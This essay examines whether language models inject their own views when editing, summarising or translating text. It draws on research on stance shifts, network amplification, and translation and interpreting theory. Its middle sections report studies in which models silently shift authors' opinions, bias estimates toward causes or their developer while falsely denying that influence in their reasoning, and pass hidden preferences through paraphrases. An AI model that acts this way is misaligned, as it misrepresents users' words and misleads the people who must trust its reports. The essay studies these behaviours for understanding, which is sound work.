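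These rates come from arguments that a model wrote from a label, not from edits of an author's text, and Liu and colleagues leave longer chains to future work. The invented matrix suggests what a longer chain might do. Of the arguments that start at "Agree", 30% are still there after one round and 12.5% after two. In the long run, about 93% would be at "Agree strongly" and the rest at "Agree". Such a chain can settle on either side, depending on where the author starts, and it makes the author sound more extreme without changing sides.

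### Exaggeration or neutrality?

Liu and colleagues found mostly exaggeration, while Ghafouri and Ferrara found that text shifted toward moderate confidence and calm. Some studies of political summaries also report a shift toward the political centre, but their evidence is weak.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two groups measured different things. Suppose an angrier version of the Mill Street letter reads, "I am furious, and I am inclined to think the closure was a mistake." If a model turns this into "The closure was a mistake," the letter becomes calmer but its position firmer. The change would count as a move toward neutral on a measure of emotion and as exaggeration on a measure of stance.

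The tasks also encourage different changes to the text. A model that writes from the label "Agree" has no hedges to preserve, and a request for an argument encourages it to persuade. A model that passes on the important parts of a text can easily treat anger, attributions and minor objections as unimportant. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, some of the exaggeration arose only because a model read the text.

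Both results could be explained if models tend to move text toward a moderately firm position, making tentative texts firmer and emphatic ones milder. That fits the chains that ended in moderate confidence, but not GPT-5.4, which left nearly all strong positions strong. The task therefore probably matters more than any single preferred level of confidence. A better test would have models both edit and summarise the same hedged and emphatic texts, and have people rate emotion and stance separately.

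### When people read one another's edited posts

On a social network, people read posts that a model has edited, adjust their own opinions and write new posts, which a model edits again. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by having each person repeatedly combine their initial opinion with the edited opinions of the people they follow:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion

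The number λ is the weight people give to their initial opinion. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and λ = 0.2, with m = 0.9 and v = 0.7 as before. One edit moves a post from 0.5 to 0.52, a shift of 0.02. After reading such posts, people hold an opinion of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. They write new posts from there, the model shifts those too, and after the next round the average is about 0.528. It stops moving when

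x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07)

which gives x ≈ 0.557. Without the model, everyone would have stayed at 0.5. The settled average has therefore moved by about 0.057, nearly three times the effect of one edit. The general formula is:

settled shift = shift from one edit × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The effect depends heavily on how stubborn people are. With λ = 0.5, the settled shift is slightly smaller than the shift from one edit. As λ approaches 0, the settled shift approaches ten times the shift from one edit, the same as in a chain of models with no people in between.

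This formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them, which rules out celebrities. It also assumes that a model edits every post, that readers take the edited opinion at face value, and that people never change who they follow.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations. They used the real connections among about 80,000 Twitter users and estimated the effect of editing from Gemma 3 12B's rewrites. When 60% of users had their posts edited in the simulations on abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average effect of one round of edits. But the users' opinions and stubbornness were invented, and the simulated users who adopted the model published every edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues have not measured this amplification on a real platform and call for a large user study to do so.

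The nearest evidence from real conversations is about who talks to whom. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, had 711 US residents discuss political topics in small online groups, which they could leave or join between rounds. A language model suggested messages to some of them. People remained about as separated by opinion as before when the suggestions reflected only the participant's own view, but groups became more mixed when the suggestions also took account of other members' views. Many participants used few or none of the suggestions. A model of opinion on a real network would therefore need to allow for people who ignore suggested edits, and also for groups whose membership changes.

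## Are the changes the model's own beliefs, or something else?

A model's own leanings probably cause some of the directional bias in its edits, but several other causes could produce a similar pattern. Models' stated opinions match the direction of their edits only moderately well. Adding an opinion to a model's instructions changes its edits, and a single line in a platform's instructions can bias what a model writes about other people's posts. The best evidence that models' preferences affect their output without the models acknowledging it comes from estimates, grades and advice, where they had no source text to preserve.

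### Six explanations and what they predict

Suppose a model turns the Mill Street letter into a post that welcomes the closure. The model may favour closing shopping streets to cars. Or the author may have asked for an engaging post, and engaging posts are often upbeat. The operator, the company that built the product around the model, may also have told it to support local councils. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change the request, the instructions or the author's position and see whether the post's slant changes too.

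| Possible cause | What an experimenter should find |
|---|---|
| The model's own view | Texts on both sides move toward the answer the model gives when asked directly |
| The kind of text requested | The bias changes with the request and shrinks when the user asks only for a grammar check |
| Training for politeness or safety | Rude and harsh texts change most, whichever side they take |
| The operator's instructions | The bias disappears when the operator removes the instruction |
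| A guess at what the user wants | Texts stay on the author's side and may take it more strongly |
| An error in the measurement | People who read both versions see no shift |

Some of these causes overlap. Training a model not to demean women may lead it both to state feminist opinions and to remove insults from anti-feminist posts. Its edits would then match its opinions, even if neither caused the other.

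### Do edits follow the opinions that models state?

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about a topic and made the answer begin with "I believe that". They scored the statements with the classifiers they had used for the edited posts, then compared each model's average opinion on a topic with the average bias in its edits. Across five models and six Twitter topics, the correlation was 0.41, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They take this as a sign that a model's opinion influences its edits even when it is told to keep the user's meaning.

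A correlation of 0.41 means that stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in bias. The models had similar opinions and similar biases, so the 30 pairs of model and topic are closer to six independent cases, one per topic, than to 30. The same classifiers also measured both opinion and bias. If they tend to rate polished prose about feminism as feminist, both scores will rise together whatever the model's leaning. Random errors in the scores would instead make a real relationship look weaker. The models also gave their opinions in response to only one wording of the question, which is not enough to establish a consistent leaning.

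Atheism is the main exception, because the models expressed positive opinions of it but tended to shift posts against it. This may be because many of the posts labelled as against atheism are devotional, such as "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!", while some of those in favour mock religion. A model that makes every post warmer will strengthen the devotion and weaken the mockery. Gemma 3 12B, for example, changed a post that said Jesus "wasn't real" into one about how his story "continues to inspire". GPT-5.6 Luna, however, moved slightly more posts toward atheism than away from it.

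### Upbeat posts and polite ones

Models also added enthusiasm to posts about politicians. One user remarked that liberals didn't like Donald Trump's rise in the polls, and Ministral 3 8B added a "bright" path forward built on shared dreams. Another user wanted Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails, and Qwen3 32B began its version with "I'm sending love". Each post became more favourable to its candidate. A single political leaning probably doesn't explain both changes, but a request to make a post more engaging easily could. The student essays on self-driving cars fit this explanation too, because they changed much less when models were asked only to correct the grammar. However, a grammar check leaves less room for any kind of bias.

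Enthusiasm for whatever a post is about can't explain all the results. It would have shifted arguments towards supporting the death penalty, but all nine models switched far more of them from for to against than the other way. It would also have clearly favoured cloning and school uniforms, but GPT-5.6 Luna's switches on those topics were almost evenly balanced. Something specific to each topic must also matter, whether that is the model's leaning, the way people on each side write, or an error in the classifiers.

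Training for politeness could have such an effect if one side of a topic tends to write more harshly. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) shows that training for one trait can change others. The researchers trained separate versions of eight open-weight models for each of 15 traits, including empathy, fairness and humour. Training for one trait also made the models express related traits, and sometimes contrasting ones, when they wrote about 212 political topics. Training for any of the 15 made the models more validating and sycophantic. A developer could therefore change how a model handles an angry post without choosing a political position for the model. The study did not test edits, so the size of that effect is unknown.

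Summaries provide some evidence of softening. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that the summary tools in web browsers weakened the partisan stances of news articles much more often than they strengthened them, for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets alike. But the tools, especially Microsoft's Edge, weakened the stances of pro-Republican articles more. A simple habit of softening should affect both sides equally. The difference could mean that the models lean toward the Democrats, or that the pro-Republican articles had a stronger slant to begin with.

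### When the prompt supplies the view

Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma 3 12B to support conservative or liberal views, using six phrases that ranged from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". As the phrases became more liberal, the model's edits became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump. The model also had instructions to keep the user's meaning, so a view in the prompt can affect edits despite such instructions.

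This is better evidence of cause than the correlation, because only the phrase changed. But Gemma may have followed the phrase as a request to write like a conservative or a liberal, rather than edited according to a leaning it acquired in training.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) came closer to testing whether a preference changes a faithful paraphrase. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to paraphrase sentences without distorting them. The request included the line "You are a lens, not a filter". Some sentences had nothing to do with animals, while others insulted the animal the model had been told it loved, for example by calling dolphins "vicious bullies".

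A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. A third model checked a sample of the rest, and the researchers read the ones it flagged. They found that the paraphrasing model had softened or reversed an insult in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and 0.1% of the eagle ones. So a model instructed to have a strong preference can still produce many paraphrases that keep a contrary opinion. But these percentages exclude the paraphrases that the first check rejected, and it rejected paraphrases of the insulting sentences more often. Some of those may have softened the insults, and an ordinary user would have received them.

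The preference did leave a trace in the accepted paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them and asked the copies to name their favourite animal.

| Favourite animal of the paraphrasing model | Increase after training on unrelated sentences | Increase after training on insults to that animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
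| Elephant | 2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | – |

The increases are measured against copies trained on paraphrases by a model with no stated favourite. A fifth animal, the owl, showed no statistically significant effect. Searches for suspicious words did not reveal how the preference had passed from one model to the other. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the result with Llama 3.1 8B and a preference for tigers, and traced the transfer to a single direction in the network's internal numbers. Adding or removing that direction controlled whether the preference passed to the other model.

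A preference can therefore affect the wording of a paraphrase without changing its meaning in any way the checks could detect. The effect on another copy of the same model is weak evidence of how a human reader would respond.

A more decisive experiment would train one copy of a model to favour street closures and another to oppose them. Both copies would edit the same hedged letters, and people would score the edits without knowing which copy made them. Because the request, the operator's instructions and the rest of the training would be identical, any consistent difference between the edits would have to come from the copies' opposing views.

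### Guessing what the user wants

Models may also adjust their answers to suit the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested this in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked for the system's position on a topic and pressed it twice for a direct answer. All six systems adapted to the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every leaning, Grok adapted only to conservatives, and Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and hardly ever answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position for every user.

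In an edit, the source text usually shows what the author thinks, so a model that accommodates the author should keep the post on the author's side or make it more emphatic. Accommodating the author could explain why Llama 3.1 8B turned a wry remark with the hashtag #feminist into a declaration of pride, but not why Gemma 3 12B moved about three-fifths of anti-feminist posts to the feminist side. Gemma might be accommodating the posts' likely readers instead, but Timoneda tested a different kind of accommodation.

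The Gemma results also show how much a model's apparent opinion depends on the method used to elicit it. In Timoneda's conversations, Gemma took no position on abortion. Tsirtsis and colleagues got opinions from Gemma 3 12B by supplying the start of its answer, and its edits moved many more posts toward supporting abortion than toward opposing it. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemma, but a model that declines to give an opinion can evidently still favour one side in its edits.

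### One line in X's instructions

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button, which has its chatbot Grok add context to another user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using the instructions that X had published. Grok wrote three points about each post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 points. GPT-5.4 then classified each point as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

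Grok's points supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. For pro-choice posts, 35% of points supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most points supported the author's position and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated points about the same post, the estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38), and the gap in opposition was 4 percentage points (1 to 8).

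The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good response. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed each in turn and found that only one significantly increased both gaps. That guideline was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". (*Based* is approving internet slang for someone who states unpopular opinions without apology.) It added about 20 points to the gap in support and 5 to the gap in opposition. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant, although a test with 78 posts could easily miss a small one.

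Most of the tilt against abortion in Grok's output depended on the operator's wording, though someone who saw only the output might conclude that the model opposed abortion. Since that wording doesn't mention abortion, Grok must have learned to associate challenging the mainstream with pro-life arguments, so the instruction and the training seem to have produced the tilt together. Such an instruction can't explain the biases in the editing experiment, where the prompts didn't contain one. Grok was also adding context to a post, which is a looser task than rewriting one.

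### Influence that models don't disclose

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues looked for cases where a model's values affect its answer against the user's wishes. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except for one detail that should not affect the answer.

In one task, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. A paired prompt swaps the two causes. The threshold is the median of the model's estimates without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should send money to the good cause half the time.

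Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. The other main comparisons were about AI companies.

| Task | Detail that varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance that the AI bubble will burst within five years | The company the user might invest in | Claude gave lower chances for Anthropic, its developer, than for other companies; GPT showed no bias; Gemini gave slightly higher chances for Google |
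| List research relevant to a job offer | The user's current employer and the company making the offer | Claude's lists favoured taking a job at Anthropic and staying in one; GPT showed no bias |
| Choose the best of four answers | The model named as each answer's author | Claude preferred answers labelled as Claude's to those labelled as GPT-4o's; GPT did the reverse on one of two sets of questions |

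In the grading task, the same model had written all four answers and the labels were random. Telling the graders to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude but not in GPT.

Betley and colleagues looked at whether the models acknowledged the influence in their reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. In one case, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated fewer than 40 million giraffe spots. Its estimates went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, and it repeatedly called them honest in its reasoning. Qwen3.6 stated in its reasoning that it should aim for the good cause.

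A single answer can't show whether the bet affected it, because some estimates would have landed on the good side anyway. Betley and colleagues therefore calculated the minimum number of false denials. Suppose that a share *b* of answers is biased and always lands on the good side, while the rest land there half the time. If 90% of all answers land on the good side, then

b + 0.5 × (1 − b) = 0.9

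which gives b = 0.8. Out of 100 answers, 80 are biased and 10 of the others land on the good side by chance. If 60 of the 90 good-side answers came with a denial of bias (an invented figure), at most 10 of those denials could be true, so at least 50 must be false.

By this method, a large share of the biased answers from Claude models came with a false denial, while Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted the influence in their reasoning. Models mostly left it out of the answers that users would see. In the grading task, a check of 250 runs per grader on each set of questions also found no mention of the labels. In the job task, most models mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time, but Claude Fable 5 noted a possible conflict of interest in its reasoning 57.6% of the time when Anthropic was making the offer.

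A model that falsely denies an influence on its answer isn't necessarily hiding it, because the model may be unable to detect it. Either way, its claim to have been impartial is weak evidence that it was.

One objection is that the models were doing what the user wanted. Someone who describes a cause as good presumably hopes it will get the money, and a wide range of guesses about giraffe spots would be reasonable. Betley and colleagues point out that the user also asked for the most accurate estimate. They tested a version in which the estimate only decided whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. This suggests that the models' tendency to please the user explains part of the bias, but perhaps not all. A better test would have the user hope for an outcome the model is likely to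 disfavour.

The company tasks largely avoid this objection, because the user shows the same hopes whichever company the prompt names. But Betley and colleagues infer that Claude values Anthropic partly from the bias itself, so this inferred value isn't independent evidence of what causes the bias. In the investment question, a model might also have ordinary reasons to consider one company safer than another. That explanation is harder to apply to the job task, where the user asked only for research on how much interesting work matters.

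In another task, Betley and colleagues did measure the preference separately. They had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it chose each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could use a clock as a source of random numbers, and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin. With the clock, GPT-5.5 often checked the time before deciding which digits would mean which activity. The ratings may partly reflect what the model considers good for the user, though they usually predicted its choices better than separate ratings of the user's welfare did.

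These tasks all ask for estimates, judgements or choices rather than edits, summaries or translations, and most of the biases toward a company were small. A source text limits what a model can write more than a question about giraffes does. The job task is the closest to a summary, because the user asked for short descriptions of research papers. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as slightly more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. But it was describing the paper from memory, and might have been more faithful if it had been given the text.

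### Where "belief" fits

The word "belief" fits best when a model replaces a stated fact with one it has learned. Llama 4 Scout did this when it corrected the date of the Battle of White Mountain, since nothing in the supplied entry suggested the right date.

Models' values are a plausible cause of the changes they make when editing text on contested topics, but not yet an established one. The lopsided switches on gun control and the death penalty are what we would expect if models had leanings on those subjects, and the ideology test shows that a view can affect an edit. But no one has combined three checks: measuring these models' leanings across many wordings, ruling out differences in how politely each side writes, and having people confirm the shifts. On atheism, the models' stated opinions predict a shift in the opposite direction from the one observed.

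Most of the other shifts can be explained without a belief or value. A model can change "did not result in" to "does not" without having a view on coffee, and it can cut "perhaps" from arguments on either side. GPT-5.4's tendency to exaggerate moderate positions on both sides also looks more like a habit than a political position.

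## Can any transformation add nothing?

A model with no opinion about Mill Street would still have to make the neighbour a man or a woman when translating the letter into French, because the English doesn't specify. Almost every transformation task involves choices of this kind, and some translation scholars conclude that nobody can transform a text neutrally. If they mean that the result always reflects the choices of whoever made it, they are right about most tasks. But that doesn't mean a model's values must change the opinion the author expressed, because a choice can affect one property of a text without affecting another.

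### The argument in three steps

1. The source text and the request allow more than one acceptable output.
2. The model returns only one, so something must select it.
3. Whatever selects it comes from outside the source text and the request, because those allowed the other outputs too.

The output therefore depends on something that neither the author nor the user supplied, which could be a view about traffic, a habit of writing short sentences, or chance. At temperature 0 the selection is not random, so the model's training alone determines it.

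The first step is true of summaries and translations, and even more clearly true of a request to "improve this", where the user hasn't said what would count as better. It is false of copying, which has one correct output. Putting a text into capitals is almost as mechanical, though it can lose information (*POLISH* could mean the nationality or shoe polish). Correcting a spelling also usually leaves one answer, since someone who writes *recieve* means *receive*. But if a theatre complains that it has lost its *costumers*, a corrector needs to know something about theatres to decide whether it means *customers*.

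### What a summary can afford to lose

The argument is stronger for summaries, because a summariser has to decide which points would be worst to lose. Suppose a summary of the Mill Street letter has room for two of the four points below. A newsletter editor wants to know what residents think, and a council officer wants to know what the closure has done. The numbers are invented and show how much each reader would mind losing each point.

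| Point in the letter | Editor | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| The author is inclined to call the closure a mistake | 5 | 1 |
| The author wants a full year of figures | 4 | 2 |
| One bakery's takings are down by a tenth | 2 | 5 |
| The air is probably cleaner | 1 | 4 |

The loss from a summary is the sum of the weights of the points it omits. The editor's loss is smallest (2 + 1 = 3) when the summary keeps the first two points, and the officer's is smallest (1 + 2 = 3) when it keeps the last two. Both summaries are accurate, but they have no points in common.

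Giving every point the same weight doesn't avoid the judgement. All six pairs would be equally good, so choosing among them would need some other basis. The result would also depend on how someone divided the letter into points. If the fall in takings and its size counted as separate points, the bakery would get twice the weight.

An author's emphasis gives some guidance about which details matter most, and a user can give more by saying who the summary is for. Without that, the ranking has to come from the model's training. Leaving out the bakery has the same effect as explicitly giving it a low weight.

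### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that there is often no fact about which translation is correct.

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that these tests can't rule out "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as".

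Quine thought the problem extended from single words to whole sentences. Two linguists could write complete translation manuals that both fitted everything the speakers did but translated some sentences in conflicting ways. He held that there is nothing more to meaning than what people's observable behaviour can reveal, so he concluded that neither manual would be uniquely correct.

The linguist still has to choose a translation. In passages collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine describes the linguist guessing what the speakers probably believe and avoiding translations that would have them say something obviously false. The linguist also has to decide how strange the speakers' beliefs can seem for the sake of a simpler grammar, which Quine calls "weighing incommensurable values". The linguist's own idea of what is plausible therefore affects the translation.

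Quine's linguist assumes that speakers are sensible because there is little other evidence of what they mean. A model translating *2013* from English into French can tell what the date means without that assumption, so the assumption doesn't justify changing it to *1620*, even if *1620* is correct.

Many philosophers reject Quine's conclusion. Noam Chomsky objected that any evidence fits more than one theory, in physics as much as in translation, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is different because more than one translation would still fit even after someone had settled on a complete theory of nature. Others, including John Searle, object that Quine's thesis also applies to one's own language, so people would not know exactly what they themselves meant. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*,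 argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not high. Quine did not deny that people translate successfully in practice.

The three-step argument doesn't depend on Quine being right. Even if *a mistake* has one exact meaning in the Mill Street letter, a French translator still has to choose between *une erreur* and *une faute*. If Quine is right, a request to "keep the meaning" raises a further problem, because there would not always be one definite meaning to keep.

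### Equivalence or purpose?

Translation theorists have disagreed about what a translator should try to keep. Eugene Nida, a linguist who worked on Bible translation, believed that there could be "no fully exact translations". In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), he distinguished formal equivalence, which stays as close as possible to the form and content of the original, from dynamic equivalence, which tries to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the first readers had.

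In Romans 16:16, Paul tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and probably adds a footnote about greetings in New Testament times. J. B. Phillips aimed for equivalent effect and wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around". That keeps the friendliness but loses the kiss and the holiness. Nida thought the right method depended largely on the message, the translator's purpose and the audience. Where content and style conflict, he gave priority to content.

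Dynamic equivalence requires the translator to judge what matters in the original and what would have the same effect on readers now. *1940s–1950s*, the introduction to one part of an anthology of translation theory, describes Nida's advice to translate *desert* as "abandoned place" for Maya readers, who could not conceive of land without vegetation unless someone had cleared it for maize. It objects that the translator constructs the meaning the two versions supposedly share and adapts it to the new readers' culture.

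Reiß and Vermeer (2014), in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, a book that first appeared in German in 1984, put purpose above equivalence. Their approach is known as skopos theory, from the Greek for "purpose", and they write its main rule as

Trl. = f(sk)

A text has no single translation, because how to translate it depends on what the translation is for. If someone wants the opening of Genesis as a magical text, the sound of the words matters more than their meaning, but the meaning comes first for a reader who wants information.

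Reiß and Vermeer also do not require a translation to have the same effect as the original. They compare the *Iliad* in Homer's time to a television soap opera, and few modern adults would read it that way. Critics complained that without requiring the same effect, it was hard to say what counts as a translation. But a translation's purpose can be strict, and students at the University of Mainz (2018) point out in a report on the theory that Vermeer accepted imitating the source text as a possible purpose.

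A stated purpose leaves a translator fewer choices. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, Nord (2005) has translators work from a brief that states what the translation is for. People who paste a letter into a chatbot and type "translate this" have given the model no brief.

Even a good brief leaves some decisions open. Reiß, who wrote the second half of the book, says that translators must decide which features of a text matter and rank them, because a translation often can't keep them all. An older name for this was "the art of appropriate sacrifice". She thinks these decisions are unavoidably subjective but not arbitrary, because the text provides evidence for and against them.

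One of her examples is Jean Webster's novel *Daddy-Long-Legs*, in which an orphan called Judy writes letters to a benefactor she doesn't know. English has only *you*, but a German translator must choose between the formal *Sie* and the familiar *du*. One translator had Judy change to *du* in her first letter from college. Another waited six months, until the benefactor sent Judy flowers while she was ill. Reiß prefers the later change, because the matron of the orphanage had told Judy to be respectful. Context like this can rule out many choices that seem open when a sentence is read alone.

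### Choices that leave the opinion alone

Something must choose, then, but the choice may have nothing to do with the property the user cares about. Let x be a source text, T(x) its transformed version and p(x) the value of some property of the text, such as its stance on a scale from −2 to +2. The transformation preserves p if

p(T(x)) = p(x) for every text x

An invariant is a property that a transformation must preserve. Suppose the invariant is the author's stance on Mill Street, and a model chooses the neighbour's sex at random. That choice adds something to the letter but doesn't change the stance. Making every baker a man wouldn't change the stance either, although it would be a different kind of bias.

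A weaker condition is that the changes average zero over many texts:

average of p(T(x)) − p(x) = 0

Shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so a model could meet this condition and still misrepresent every author. This would matter to anyone whose letter it misrepresented, though perhaps not to a reader who only wants the average opinion across many letters.

Whether a transformation preserves a property also depends on how finely one measures it. The two French versions of the author's hedge, *j'ai tendance à penser* and *j'aurais tendance à penser*, would probably get the same score on a five-point scale but might get different scores on a hundred-point scale.

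A model can preserve every property of the original letter only by returning it unchanged, because one of those properties is its exact sequence of words. A transformation can therefore be pure only relative to a list of invariants, the properties it must preserve.

Choosing the list involves values, since leaving tone off a list that includes facts means treating tone as expendable. But the user can choose the list, or the company that offers the model can publish one, and neither has to share or even know the model's view of street closures. The model still has to interpret the list, and an instruction such as "keep the tone" leaves room for disagreement about what the tone is. A list of invariants therefore limits the influence of a model's values but may not eliminate it.

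### Two invariants that conflict

Some lists are impossible to satisfy. In *Daddy-Long-Legs*, Judy jokes about the competition for baths at her college with "It's the early bird that catches the tub". Suppose a German translator wants to keep both the literal meaning and the playful tone, which comes from altering a familiar proverb. Reiß compares two published translations of the line.

| Translation, put back into English | Keeps the bird and the tub | Plays on a proverb German readers know | Makes the point about getting there first |
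|---|---|---|---|
| "Only the early bird catches the bathtub" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "First come, first bathed" | No | Yes | Yes |

The second version adapts the proverb *Wer zuerst kommt, mahlt zuerst*, meaning that whoever reaches the mill first grinds their grain first. Reiß thinks German readers would not recognise a proverb behind the literal version and would miss the joke. She prefers the second because the novel uses such jokes to show how witty Judy is. Someone using the sentence to teach English idioms might reasonably prefer the first.

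Even the most skilled translator has to give up either the plain wording or the joke, but both versions make Judy's point about the baths. A conflict between two invariants doesn't have to affect a third, so a model that can't keep both the tone and the wording of an opinion piece may still be able to keep its stance.

### What interpreters and translators promise

For these choices, professional codes specify what must not change and what practitioners should do when they are unsure. The code of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT, 2012) defines accuracy as transferring a message completely while preserving its "content and intent". Members must not "soften, strengthen or alter" what people say, but they must also use their "best professional judgement" to stay faithful to the meaning. One can read this as allowing judgement about the wording but not about the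 message.

What an interpreter must preserve depends on the setting. U.S. Courts' *Ethics, Professional Conduct, Courtroom Protocol, and Interpreting Skills* requires interpreters in federal courts to preserve the level of language as well as the content, so a witness who speaks crudely should sound crude in English too. By contrast, a U.S. Courts glossary says conference interpreters often make "necessary adjustments to the speech". Iowa's rule for legal interpreters, *Code. Prof. Cond. Ct. Inter. & Trans. Canon 1* (2024), calls for the "closest natural equivalent" of the original message. Nida used almost the same words to define dynamic equivalence, so even a strict legal duty of accuracy doesn't require a word-for-word translation.

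AUSIT advises interpreters who can't tell what someone means to ask that person to repeat, rephrase or explain it, where circumstances permit. Under *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.310*, an interpreter who meets a term with no direct equivalent should ask the court's permission to explain the problem. The Australian, Florida and federal rules require interpreters to correct their mistakes. Federal interpreters must also report any doubts that they can do an assignment competently.

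Translators can't usually interrupt the author, but they can add notes. Nida recommended marginal notes for puns and other features that a translation can't reproduce. The King James Bible italicises words that its translators added so the English would make sense, which lets readers see some of the additions.

Notes can interfere with the text, though. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset argued in an essay that languages preserve beliefs people no longer hold. In Spanish, he wrote, saying that the sun rises amounts to saying that a male being performs an action, but the German word for the sun is feminine. One translator kept the male being and explained in a note that this referred to Spanish. Reiß objected that the note distracted readers from the argument and made a literary essay read like a scholarly article. In her own translation she made the being female, which preserved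 the argument and the style but changed what Ortega had written about Spanish.

### The interpreter as a conduit

An interpreter can change a conversation without mistranslating a word. Many codes and training courses present the interpreter as a conduit that carries a message without affecting it, but this is not literally true. In one anecdote in *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation*, a sign language interpreter stopped a college discussion because everyone was talking at once, and the students then tried to speak one at a time.

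The idea that a transformation can add nothing may still be a useful fiction. A court needs to treat a witness's testimony as the witness's own, and could hardly function if lawyers held the interpreter responsible for it. AUSIT states that interpreters and translators are not responsible for what their clients say or write, and bars them from giving opinions or advice during an assignment. People who have never worked with an interpreter also need to know what to expect, and *Rewriting the AUSIT Code of Ethics* points out that such codes often set ground rules and educate clients as well as practitioners. A rule against softening an insult can be worth having even if no interpreter follows it perfectly.

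Lambert (2018), in *How ethical are codes of ethics?*, objects that the fiction hides the translator's judgement. His examples include a charter from the International Federation of Translators that requires every translation to "render exactly the idea and form of the original". He considers this impossible, and Nida's examples suggest that he is right. Lambert argues that such promises reassure clients and help agencies sell translations and associations sell memberships. This resembles Venuti's complaint that fluent translations make translators invisible, but Lambert places more of the blame on the profession. His evidence comes mainly from the wording of codes and other scholars' analyses of them, so it doesn't show how many clients believe the promise or buy because of it.

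In one case he recounts, the charity Refugee Action had a code that presented interpreters as neutral but also let them advise on a client's case off the record. The client could not know that the interpreter had influenced the advice. This is more troubling than an exaggerated promise or a simplified account of a difficult job, because the image of a conduit concealed a second role that interpreters actually had.

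A chatbot that returns a "polished" letter without comment seems much like a conduit. Some professional safeguards would be hard for it to adopt. AUSIT, for example, tells members to decline or offer to withdraw from work where their personal beliefs make impartiality difficult. A model would first have to recognise that a leaning was affecting its output, and the false denials by Claude models in the giraffe experiment suggest that it might not. Asking about an unclear point is easier. Before translating the Mill Street letter into French, a model could ask about the neighbour's sex, or pick one and note the choice.

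## How can anyone check what a model changed?

A model may return a text with a question about one unclear point and unmentioned changes to others. Users can catch many of these changes, such as a missing hedge or a reversed argument, by comparing the result with the original. This comparison won't reveal a slight lean toward one side, which only appears in an average over many texts. Finding a lean takes an auditor who can test the system on hundreds of texts and score them with a method that doesn't share the model's bias.

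### Comparing two versions of a text

Suppose a user asks a model to correct the grammar of the Mill Street letter and gets this back:

> The council closed Mill Street to cars in March. My neighbour runs the bakery there, and takings are down by a tenth as a result. The air is cleaner. I think the closure was a mistake, but I would want a full year of figures before I said so to the council.

A word-by-word comparison finds the longest series of words that both versions contain in the same order, and marks everything else as deleted or inserted. Here it would mark four changes. The user wanted the first, from *is* to *are*. The model also added *as a result* and cut *probably* and *am inclined to*.

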